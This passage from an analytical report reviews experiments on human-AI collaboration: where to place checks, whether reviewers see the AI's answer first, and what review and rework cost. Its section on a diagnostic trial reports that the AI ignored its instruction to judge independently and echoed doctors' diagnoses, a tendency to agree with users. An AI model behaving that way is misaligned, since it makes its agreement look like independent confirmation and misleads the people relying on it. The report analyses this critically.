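A single final check with a catch rate of 60 per cent reduces that to about 9 in 100. A check after every step with the same catch rate leaves about 10 in 100 and takes more time. Suppose each check takes 4 minutes, redoing a step takes 12, and an error found at the end means redoing every step from the faulty one onwards, about three on average. Checking and rework then take about 9 minutes per job with the final check and about 22 with the five separate checks.

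Checking each step is more useful when errors become harder to see later, as a misread report does once it has been added into a total. If the final check caught only 20 per cent of faulty jobs, 18 in 100 jobs would still be wrong. Step checks are also more useful when redoing a job takes a lot of work.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted numerical errors in a pipeline of AI agents to test where to place automatic checks. Without checks, 60.7 per cent of the errors survived to the end. A check after the last agent reduced this only to 58.4 per cent, while the same check after every agent reduced it to 16.2 per cent. The paper attributes the difference to timing alone, but the final check could only detect errors, because no agent was left to correct them. A person at a final checkpoint could send the work back, so the result probably exaggerates the disadvantage of checking late.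 Even when the checks after each agent caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one about a third of the time.

Teams can also choose from many arrangements between one check and five. *Sherlock* (2025), a system for running AI workflows, deliberately introduces faults to find the steps where an error most damages the final output, and places automatic checks there. It also uses speculative execution, starting later steps before the check on an earlier one has finished. In the safety-training job, the AI could draft the assessment while the analyst was still checking the 200 answers. If she changed many of them, the team would discard the draft but lose little human labour.

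*When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates the best stopping points for a person who supervises an AI agent. At each stop, the user checks whether the work so far looks right. If it doesn't, she searches the steps since the last stop for the first error, corrects it, and has the agent redo the rest. More frequent stops mean more checking but leave fewer steps to search and redo. The method starts from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next stop from each point. The stops need not be evenly spaced, and in one example the user checks at the second, third and fifth states.

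### Running several steps under one check

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) makes an economic argument for fewer checks. In its model, a person can do a step by hand or let the AI do it and check the output. The person can also give the AI several consecutive steps as a chain and check only the last step's output. If that output fails, the AI repeats the whole chain until the output passes. The expected human time is the time one final check takes, divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

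Their main example has three steps, with costs in units of time:

| Step | By hand | One check of the AI's output | AI's chance of success | Cheapest option for the step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | By hand, 25 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | By hand, 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | AI with a check, 4/0.90 ≈ 4.4 |

Choosing the option that takes the least labour for each step separately requires 35.4 units of labour in total. If the AI does all three steps as a chain, they succeed together with probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.2565, so it needs about four attempts. At 4 units of labour per attempt, the person spends 4/0.2565 ≈ 15.6 units. The AI does the second step in this chain even though it fails at it 70 per cent of the time and a person would do that step with less labour.

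Most of the saving comes from the first step, which takes 25 units to do or check but which the AI nearly always gets right. Chaining the first two steps with a check after the second, then checking the third separately, takes about 16.7 units, only about one more than chaining all three with a single check at the end. If checking the output of all three steps together took 4.3 units instead of 4, using two checks would take slightly less labour. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a check might take more labour as the chain gets longer, and argue that chaining still saves labour if the increase is small.

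A more serious problem is that the model assumes a perfect final check. If the reviewer caught only 60 per cent of failed attempts, she would accept a result sooner, after about 1.8 attempts on average, and her labour would fall to about 7 units. But 54 per cent of the results she accepted would be wrong. Even if she caught 95 per cent, about one accepted result in eight would be wrong, because the chain fails so often that many bad results reach her. The model also assumes that attempts are independent, but an AI that misunderstands the rule for what counts as support may fail in the same way every time.

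The model is more convincing on the order of the steps. In another example, a job has two steps that the AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, people do all four steps by hand, at a total cost of 28. If the two steps the AI does fairly well are adjacent, one check can cover both, and the total falls to about 24.2. Data on how people use AI fit this prediction, since the steps they give to AI tend to be adjacent, but the data don't show whether the results were right.

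### Checking only the answers that need it

A reviewer finds errors faster if she knows where to look. Suppose the AI marks 50 of the 200 answers as doubtful, and those 50 contain 20 of its 30 errors. If she catches 60 per cent of the errors in the answers she checks, each correction takes about 29 minutes among the marked answers and 112 minutes among the other 150. If an uncorrected error wastes an hour, she should check the 50 and release the rest unchecked.

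Two models from 2026 turn this idea into formal rules. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a team deciding between two proportions, such as whether 10 or 20 per cent of its documents have some defect. The procedure, SCALE, chooses for each document whether to ask the AI, a person, or the AI first and then perhaps a person. It keeps a running score of how strongly the evidence favours one proportion over the other, and stops when the score crosses a set limit. After an AI answer, a human answer is worth only the information it adds, so SCALE asks people where their answers should add the most for their price.

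In simulations, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time. Each AI answer cost one unit, and so did obtaining each document. The test allowed a 1 per cent risk of error in each direction. When a human answer cost 10 units, SCALE cost 1,093 units, compared with 1,718 for a test that used only people and 2,021 for one that used only the AI. This was a saving of 36 per cent over the cheaper alternative. The saving fell to about 20 per cent when a human answer cost 5 or 20 units, and disappeared at 2 or 50, because one source was then clearly better value. With stricter limits on error, the largest saving was 39 per cent.

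SCALE would suit the safety-training team if the team needed only the share of reports that support the claim. It would not check all 200 answers, so anyone who looked up report 57 might find an AI answer that nobody had verified. Ham and colleagues also treat every human answer as correct, but the analysts in the example are wrong on a fifth of the reports. The team would also need to know the AI's error rates or estimate them from a pilot in which people and the AI judge the same documents.

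Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, instead limit the error rate among answers released without review. One AI writes an answer, and a second scores it and suggests changes, for up to ten rounds. If a score reaches a threshold, the system releases the answer. Otherwise, an expert takes over. Each possible release rule sets a threshold and a number of rounds, and experts judge a sample of the answers it would release. A statistical test then approves only rules whose error rate is convincingly below the limit, and the team uses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, everything goes to the experts.

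They tested this on questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent risk of approving a rule that breaks it. With 1,000 expert judgments, the method released an average of 2.5 per cent of new answers, because in 27 of 30 repetitions it approved no rule. With 5,000 judgments, it released about 24 per cent. The error rate among released answers was about 1.2 per cent in both cases. The "expert judgments" came from a corrected answer key, so the method might need more judgments if they came from real experts, who sometimes disagree or make mistakes.

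Releasing an answer after several high scores in a row, without any human judgments, worked poorly. At the two lower thresholds, this rule released 77 to 87 per cent of answers, but 5.7 to 8.2 per cent of those were wrong. Requiring several perfect scores in a row kept errors within the limit but released almost nothing. The confidence bands in the CHAP protocol are rules of the same kind, so a team that adopts them without testing them cannot be sure of the error rate.

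Collecting the evidence takes many judgments, especially when the AI's error rate is only slightly below the limit. In a separate simulation, a rule whose error rate was five percentage points below the limit needed about 600 judgments, and one that was one point below needed 16,300. With the times from the safety-training example, 5,000 judgments at 4 minutes each would take 333 hours. If the team can then release 24 per cent of later reports and save 12 minutes on each one released, it recovers that labour after roughly 6,900 reports. The test could therefore suit an insurer that handles claims every day, but not a team with 200 reports. The guarantee holds only while the AI systems stay the same, so a new model version would require a new test.

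### What people learn from the work

The accuracy of the analyst and the AI has been fixed so far, but *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models cases where it changes with practice. In one model, each case has three stages that must all be right, and experts have time to review only one stage of one case per period. A review can correct the case, improve the expert's skill and provide feedback that improves the AI. Reviewing the stage where the AI was least accurate, and using the more skilled expert to break ties, produced about 11 per cent more net output over 30 periods than assigning reviews at random. This approach also did better than the best fixed schedule, but almost all of that advantage disappeared if the AI didn't learn from corrections. A team whose AI never receives its corrections therefore has little reason to expect that advantage.

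Heydari uses another model to test whether independent human work can be worthwhile when the AI is already better than the people. The model has 25 equally common types of case. The AI always solves 20 and never solves the other five, its blind spots. The analyst can initially solve ten of the types the AI solves and one of its blind spots. In AI-led work, she uses the AI's answer. In independent work, she attempts the case first and the team then combines the two answers, which takes extra effort valued at 0.06 of a correct case.

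At the start, AI-led work is the better choice, worth 0.80 per case against 0.80 + 1/25 − 0.06 = 0.78 for independent work. Whenever the analyst meets a type she can't yet solve, she has an even chance of learning it. But in AI-led work she never attempts the blind-spot cases herself, so she doesn't learn to solve them. After 30 cases of AI-led work, switching to independent work is still worth only 0.78 per case, but after 30 cases of independent work, it is worth about 0.85, which makes it the better choice.

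In this model, AI-led work stops the analyst from developing the skills that would complement the AI, but it doesn't erode existing skills, because the model doesn't include forgetting. Heydari treats loss through disuse as a separate process, in which a person who practises less gets worse at the task and so has more reason to delegate it next time. Adding that process to the model would presumably strengthen the case for independent work.

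An ordinary test of the analyst's accuracy might not reveal the difference. Once she has learned to solve 17 of the 25 types, her unaided accuracy is 68 per cent under either arrangement. But after AI-led work she still knows only one of the AI's blind spots, compared with an average of 2.7 after independent work. To detect this, a team would have to test her on cases the AI gets wrong.

AI-led work is still the better choice over 14 cases, and independent work leads by only about 2 per cent over 30. The model assumes that the team always recognises the right answer when either side has it. When the team combined answers less reliably, independent work still led after 30 cases in six of nine variations.

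A warning before the analyst starts can again change which arrangement is best. Suppose a signal that takes no extra labour or time marks 80 per cent of the blind-spot cases and 20 per cent of the others, and she works independently only on the marked ones. For the next case, this is better than either fixed arrangement, whichever way she trained. A signal that marks half of each group does not change which arrangement is best.

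## Experiments on seeing the AI's answer first or judging independently

Several experiments help estimate two numbers that theory leaves open: how many of the AI's wrong answers a person corrects when she can see them, and how many right answers she changes to wrong ones. The experiments give people cases with known answers, such as skin photographs or news headlines, and vary whether and when the people see the AI's answer.

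### AI advice against an independent tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with the hybrid confirmation tree, the form of parallel independent analysis in which a second person breaks ties. They used ten existing data sets, with 41,809 yes/no judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by between less than one and nearly seven percentage points.

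| Judgment | AI's accuracy | Tree's gain over advice, in points (95% interval) | Human judgments per case in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 1.49 |
| Rearrest of offenders | 67% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 1.38 |
| Skin cancer, smaller study | 83% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 1.35 |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 1.42 |
| Skin cancer, larger study | 80% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 1.33 |
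| False news headlines | 52% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 1.48 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 1.20 |
| Tone of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 1.22 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 1.25 |
| Tone of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 1.30 |

Four of the intervals include zero, so the tree's lead is clear in only six data sets. The pooled gain is 4.45 points, but more than half of the cases behind it come from the rearrest data. The unweighted average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. Advice requires one human judgment per case, and the tree requires 20 to 49 per cent more judgments.

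Nobody in these studies worked as a tiebreaker. For each case, Berger and colleagues combined the AI's answer with those of every ordered pair of people who had judged the case unaided, and calculated the decision the tree would have produced. Using every possible pair makes the estimate steadier, but recorded answers can't show how people would behave if they knew their roles. A tiebreaker may guess that any case she receives is disputed and look harder at it, and a first analyst who knows that someone else settles disputes may take less care.

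"AI advice" also covers two arrangements here, human-first work and advice shown from the start. People worked in the human-first order in the deepfake study, the rearrest study and the smaller skin-cancer study. The tree gained 5.0 points on average in those three data sets and 2.7 in the other seven. Part of the tree's lead could come from a weakness specific to human-first work, but the tasks also differ, so the order may not be the cause.

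### What people do when the AI disagrees with them

People and the AI gave different answers in about a third of cases. In those cases, people who saw the AI's advice switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The tree's tiebreakers, who never saw the AI's answer, agreed with it in 71 per cent of the disputes where it was right, but disagreed with it in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. The 47 per cent figure suggests that the tiebreakers' errors were correlated with the AI's.

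We can apply these rates to the earlier example of 200 reports, keeping the same accuracies and assuming independent errors. The AI and the analyst disagree on 58 reports, of which the AI is right on 34 and the analyst on 24. Both are wrong on another six.

| Who settles the 58 disputes | Settled correctly | Errors left in 200 reports |
|---|---|---|
| The first analyst, after seeing the AI's answer | 31 | 33 |
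| A second analyst, without seeing it | 35 | 29 |
| Nobody, because the AI's answer always stands | 34 | 30 |

The analyst in the first row catches 64 per cent of the AI's errors, slightly more than the 60 per cent that earlier calculations assumed for the checkpoint. But she also overturns 13 per cent of its correct answers, so she adds 22 errors while fixing 19. The second analyst does better, yet the tree ends up with only about one fewer error than a clean handoff, after 258 human judgments. The totals are rough because the rates come from other tasks, but they show that a checkpoint with a good catch rate doesn't necessarily help.

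The 34 per cent is the least certain of the four rates. In four of the data sets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer from group averages how often people switched. They counted some awkward cases as no switching, which may understate how often people switched.

Two different faults can produce poor use of advice: people may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or they may be too reluctant to take any. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for separating a person's ability to notice something from her readiness to say yes, gives each fault its own number. Let HR be the share of correct contrary advice that people accept and FAR the share of wrong contrary advice that they accept. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then:

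d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

A d′ of zero means that people accept good and bad advice equally often, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting advice. With HR = 0.34 and FAR = 0.20, d′ is about 0.43 and c about 0.63, so people only weakly distinguished good advice from bad and leaned towards rejecting both. To match a tiebreaker who settles 80 per cent of disputes correctly, whether the advice is good or bad, the analyst would need a d′ of about 1.68 and a c of zero.

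Reluctance may be the easier fault to correct. People judging the hotel reviews on their own were right only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the AI. When they saw the AI's answer without a statement of its accuracy, they did 6.7 points worse than the tree. Another group saw both the answer and the statement, and did 6.0 points better than the tree.

Explanations of the AI's answer helped less consistently. The tree beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, but that count overstates its advantage. In three of the 11, people saw highlighted words or examples without the AI's answer, so they had no answer to accept or reject. Only one of the other eight, from the larger skin-cancer study, has an interval that excludes zero. The tree's three losses all come from the hotel reviews, where a tiebreaker is little better than chance.

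The choice of tiebreaker matters more than the average gains suggest. Berger and colleagues sorted people into low, middle and high performers by their unaided accuracy. When a low performer broke ties, the first person would have done 1 to 3 points better with the AI's advice. When a high performer broke ties, the tree beat advice by 17 points if the first person was a low performer and by 5.6 if the first person was a high performer. Those larger gains are probably a little inflated, because the study used the same answers to rank people and to break ties, and some high scorers had been lucky. A team with one excellent analyst and one average one should still have the excellent one settle disputes.

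### Four studies with doctors

Cabitza and colleagues tested the arrangements on four medical tasks. Fourteen radiologists judged 240 knee MRIs, seeing the AI's advice from the start for half of them and only after committing to an answer for the other half. Forty-four medical professionals read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), with each person randomly assigned to one of these two orders. The other two studies tested only the human-first order. In one, 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on 18 X-rays, and in the other, 256 specialists and trainees diagnosed up to 90 short endoscopy videos.

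| Accuracy (%) | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| AI-first | 84 | 82 | not tested | not tested |
| Human-first | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| Independent with a tiebreaker (simulated) | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |
| Formula's prediction for the row above | 87 | 64 | 88 | 89 |

The AI's accuracy on the endoscopy videos is uncertain, since the paper gives 80, 82 and 84 per cent in different places. Human-first work did worse than the AI alone in three studies, and independent work did worse than the AI alone on the ECGs. These results contradict Cabitza and colleagues' claim that every arrangement combining people with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone.

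As in Berger and colleagues' comparison, no one actually acted as a tiebreaker. A program picked a participant and a case at random, compared the participant's unaided answer with the AI's, and drew a second participant if the two answers differed. Cabitza and colleagues call the advantage of independent work on MRI and endoscopy statistically significant, but their margin of error depends on the number of simulation runs, so more runs would narrow it without adding any doctors or scans. With 14 radiologists, the three-point difference between 87 and 84 is weak evidence that working independently is better than seeing the AI's answer first.

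The formula's predictions, in the last row, are close to the results throughout, and the reasoning behind it explains the poor ECG result. People are right on barely half the tracings, so a second person who settles a disagreement between the first and the AI is usually no more accurate than the first. Together, the two people outvote an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time.

The AI-first result on the ECGs is harder to explain. People who scored 54 per cent alone scored 82 per cent with an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, so they must have recognised many of its mistakes on tracings that their colleagues found very hard. The groups contained different people and saw only 20 tracings, so other studies may not find an effect of this size.

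In both studies that tested the two orders, people did better when they saw the AI's answer first, by 7 points on the MRIs and 16 on the ECGs. On the MRIs, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice gained only one point from it. Asking people to answer first is meant to protect them from automation bias, but it lowers accuracy if they then stick to their own answers over those of an AI that is more often right.

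### A randomised trial of who goes first

The main reason to doubt those order effects is that both studies used a simulated AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (preprint 2025, journal publication 2026), used a real one. In the trial, 70 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written patient cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the doctors first wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as search engines and medical databases, then pasted them into the system and revised them. The system also compared the two opinions and criticized each diagnosis.

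Two doctors graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source. The scale covered three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The doctors being tested scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's opinion, 82 per cent after seeing it as a second opinion, and 85 per cent when they saw it first.

The difference between the two orders is 3.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it can't rule out a modest advantage for either order. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. Together with the MRI and ECG results, this makes it unlikely that seeing the AI's answer first reduces accuracy much on such tasks, at least when the AI is better than the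 doctors.

The human-first order didn't save time either. Cases took 631 seconds on average with the AI first and 688 with the AI second. The difference became statistically significant only after Everett and colleagues removed six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, which raised the AI-second average to 723 seconds.

The AI in the trial also apparently couldn't reliably disregard the doctor's answers, even though its system prompt instructed it to. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of AI-second cases, but in only 3 per cent of AI-first cases. Everett and colleagues call this anchoring and connect it with the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A team that wants independent judgments therefore has to keep the analyst's answers out of the AI's prompt. In the safety-training example, pasting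 the analyst's 200 answers into the chat and asking for a fresh opinion would produce agreement that means very little.

When doctors in the AI-second group revised their answers, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, above both groups of doctors, although the differences were not statistically significant. The AI's average comes from only 30 responses, and the cases were tidy written summaries, which may suit a language model better than a real consultation would.

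### Dividing the cases between people and the AI

In the experiments described so far, people judged every case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied which cases should go to a person and what that person should see. Online participants were given a link to a web search and judged whether factual statements were true. An AI based on GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. These estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the statements given a 70 per cent probability were true.

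In the first stage, every participant saw the AI's probability for 30 statements. This let the economists estimate V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI displays probability x. Without a person, the AI's accuracy on those statements is simply x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule for dividing the work follows directly. If the AI says 95 per cent and people who see that number are right 90 per cent of the time, the AI should decide alone. If it says 55 per cent and people reach 70 per cent, a person should decide. (These human accuracies are invented for illustration.)

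When the AI was confident, people were less accurate than it was and would have done better to copy its answer. The best arrangement, according to the calculations, was to automate those cases and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's probability.

In a second stage, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*) tested five policies on new judgments. They planned to recruit 2,000 participants, each of whom would judge eight statements under every policy.

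| Who decides | What people see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest | The AI's probability | Best overall |
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest | Nothing from the AI on individual statements | No detectable difference from the best |
| People on all cases | The AI's probability | Best without automation |
| People on all cases | One of three signals, like a traffic light | No detectable difference from showing the probability |
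| People on all cases | Nothing from the AI on individual statements | Clearly worse than showing the probability |

Predictions made from the first stage were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy for all five policies, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison explained only after the results were known.

The second row is the most relevant to the three patterns. Once the AI handles the cases it is sure of, people judge the rest about as well without its advice as with it. The gain comes from dividing the cases, and checking or discussing the AI's answers adds almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how accurate the results would be if people reported their own probabilities and a program combined them optimally with the AI's. This is close to an ideal form of parallel independent analysis, but it would have been hardly more accurate than the best tested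 policy and would have required a human judgment on every statement.

Participants ignored good advice on these statements because they trusted their own information too much, although they gave the AI roughly the weight it deserved. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on the quality of their information. In an earlier experiment on medical diagnosis, the explanation given was too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may vary with the task or the people. Moehring told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that people also fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If a misleading summary has persuaded an analyst, agreement from an AI that read the same summary adds little evidence but can easily feel like confirmation.

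In the earlier medical experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar similarly found that, unless people's mistakes in using AI can be corrected, the best design usually gives a case to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person with AI help.

The economists recalculated the best policy after replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The new policy sent far fewer statements to people, though still a substantial share, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The economists recruited no new participants for this update and assumed that people would respond to a displayed probability as they had with the older model, even though the statements that remain difficult for a stronger AI may be harder for people too.

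### When human overrides make the result worse

In several of these experiments, a clean handoff would have produced the most accurate answers. The hotel reviews are the extreme case, with unaided people 51 per cent accurate and the AI 87 per cent. The formula for independent work gives roughly 70 per cent for the tree, and adding the measured gain gives about 76 per cent for people who knew the AI's accuracy. Every arrangement that gave people a say was more than ten points less accurate than the AI alone.

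The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, had already found that humans and AI together often perform worse than the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues also cite it for the finding that AI advice tends to improve people's decisions. Both results can be true because people can do better with advice than without it and still do worse than the AI.

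Another 2024 experiment, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, found the same gap with a language model. Doctors who used an ordinary chatbot did no better than doctors without it, and significantly worse than the chatbot alone. Everett and colleagues, using the same patient cases and scoring, found that doctors did gain from the AI, and they credit the redesigned system. But 32 per cent of the doctors in the earlier study had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in theirs, so experience may account for some of the improvement. Even with the redesigned system, the doctors did not outperform the AI.

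The evidence is mixed. Doctors who saw the simulated AI's answer first outperformed it in both of Cabitza and colleagues' studies that tested this order, and people who answered first outperformed it by ten points on the X-rays. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, full automation with GPT-4o did worse than sending the uncertain statements to people. So the results support a clean handoff where the AI is known to be much better than the reviewers, or where its stated confidence is high and has proved reliable.

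These experiments don't support handing work to a model based on its general reputation. In the headline study, ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but it was unsure about 65 per cent of the true ones and called another 20 per cent of them false. A team that had tested it only on false headlines would have thought it excellent, and would then have failed to identify most of the true ones if it relied on the AI's verdicts.

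### From single judgments to a whole analysis

All these experiments use separate cases that someone can grade, and in most of them a case takes a participant a few minutes or less. Little else varies, so they isolate the effect of order and independence well. Using such cases also means the results apply much better to the 200 yes/no answers in the safety-training example than to the assessment the team writes from those answers. Everett and colleagues' trial comes closest to written analysis, since each case took ten to twelve minutes and needed two doctors to grade it. None of the experiments tested what happens when two people disagree about the weight of the evidence, or when an early mistake spreads through a long document.

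The mix of cases is artificial too. Half of the headlines and half of the deepfake test videos were false, and half of the skin lesions in the larger study were cancers. Reviewers who expect half of the cases to be positive may search differently from those who see one positive case in a hundred, as in breast screening. The participants also worked for only a session or two, with no backlog and no consequences for patients or clients. These results can't show whether reviewers become careless after six months of mostly correct AI answers.

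A team can run a small version of these experiments on its own material. Cabitza and colleagues recommend a pilot in the human-first order, because it records the unaided answer, the AI's answer and the revised answer for each case. With an answer key and at least two analysts, the team can then calculate how well a clean handoff, independent work with a tiebreaker and human-first work would each have done on the same reports. AI-first work needs a separate test on fresh cases, because human-first results can't show how analysts would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first. On the knee scans, the same radiologists scored seven points higher in the AI-first order.

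## Experiments on handing over finished work and placing checks

When an AI hands over a whole spreadsheet or report, the recipient usually has to read, check and repair it before using it. Experiments on single judgments hardly measure this work, because a single judgment leaves nothing to repair. Studies of whole tasks suggest that this work can take up much or all of the time the AI saved.

### What the recipient spends

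Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 office tasks ranging from checking attendance data to designing a logo, and recorded their computer activity. The freelancers could use any software, including AI. Those who asked an AI for help with single steps worked 24.3 per cent faster than those who used none, while those who gave an AI the whole task worked 17.7 per cent slower.

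The slower group stopped building things themselves and spent their time reviewing and debugging the AI's work, which often took longer than doing the task by hand. Because they checked the result, this was closer to a checkpoint at the end of the task than to a clean handoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that people with less expertise were more likely to hand over whole tasks. The freelancers chose how to use AI, so some of the slower ones might have been slow without it too.

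The 17.7 per cent figure is also based on only about three people, because roughly a quarter of the 48 people used AI and a quarter of those gave it whole tasks. It may indicate where the time goes, but the sample is too small to plan from.

One demonstration shows the benefit of dividing a task at the right step. An agent failed to complete a data analysis because it couldn't navigate the folders. After a person gathered the files and handed them over, the agent completed the analysis correctly. Together they took 68.7 per cent less time than a person working alone.

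The best-known trial on this question is now mainly of historical interest. In the first half of 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at the research organisation METR had 16 programmers complete 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

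They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings show that they spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4 per cent waiting for it. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 minutes of waiting.

The well-known estimate of a 19 per cent slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 24 per cent slowdown in total hours. With a method suited to so few participants, the interval around the 19 per cent estimate runs from just below zero to about 42 per cent. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data can only show that AI helped on somewhere between 3 and 82 per cent of tasks.

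METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new programmers. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18 per cent (interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase) and the new programmers' time by 4 per cent (interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase).

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how much time they had spent on a task.

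Asking people how much they gain from AI doesn't solve the problem. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

### Counting review and redoing in GDPval

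GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI systems with experienced professionals on realistic work from 44 occupations. Graders from the same occupation compare the two unlabeled products and say which is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used 220 of the tasks to estimate how much time an expert would save by trying the AI first.

An expert needs an average of H = 404 minutes to do a task alone and R = 109 minutes to review the AI's product. GPT-5, released in 2025, takes about M = 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its product to the expert's in a share w = 0.39 of comparisons. Suppose the expert asks GPT-5 once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't better than her own work would be. The expected time is

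M + R + (1 − w)H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which makes her 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If she keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time is (M + R)/w, or about 291 minutes, and she is 1.39 times as fast.

| Model | Share of comparisons won | Speed without review | Speed with one try, then redoing | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
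| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Trying the AI first saves time only if w is above (M + R)/H, which is about 28 per cent here. GPT-4o's w is well below that, and repeated tries lose more time because every failed attempt requires another review.

Redoing work accounts for about two-thirds of the 360 minutes, which is probably too much. The calculation counts an AI product as a failure even when it is as good as the expert's, and it has the expert redo every failure from scratch instead of repairing it. Other graders rated only about 29 per cent of the GPT-5 products that had lost to the expert's as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only that share of the failures, she would be about 2.2 times as fast. But the calculation also favours the AI in some ways,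 because it assumes that reviewers catch every fault and leaves out the harm from the roughly 3 per cent of losing products that graders rated catastrophic.

Lijo gives a range of 1.12 to 3.56 times as fast, depending on how much work a failed product needs. The upper end assumes no repairs. No AI, however fast or accurate, could make the expert more than about 3.7 times as fast while she still spent 109 minutes on review. Lijo's paper dates from October 2026 but still uses the GPT-5 figures. A newer model that won 80 per cent of comparisons and was as quick as GPT-5 would make her about 2.1 times as fast with a single try.

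To gain much more than that, she has to review faster, which may make her miss more faults. Dell'Acqua and colleagues illustrated this risk in an experiment with management consultants, using a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI averaged 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting averaged 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time.

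The AI saved 11.5 minutes on this task but raised the share of wrong answers by 24.5 percentage points. Lijo divides the first figure by the second (11.5 / 0.245) and gets about 47 minutes, so the AI was worth using only if someone could later find and fix a wrong answer in less time than that. The task itself took less than 47 minutes without AI, but a client who has already acted on wrong advice will usually lose far more.

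### What a good handoff record saves

A person who takes over a task spends some of their effort finding out what has been done and what remains, and a good handoff record can reduce that effort. In August 2026, Bishop and colleagues published an experiment on records that an AI writes when one person takes over a task from another.

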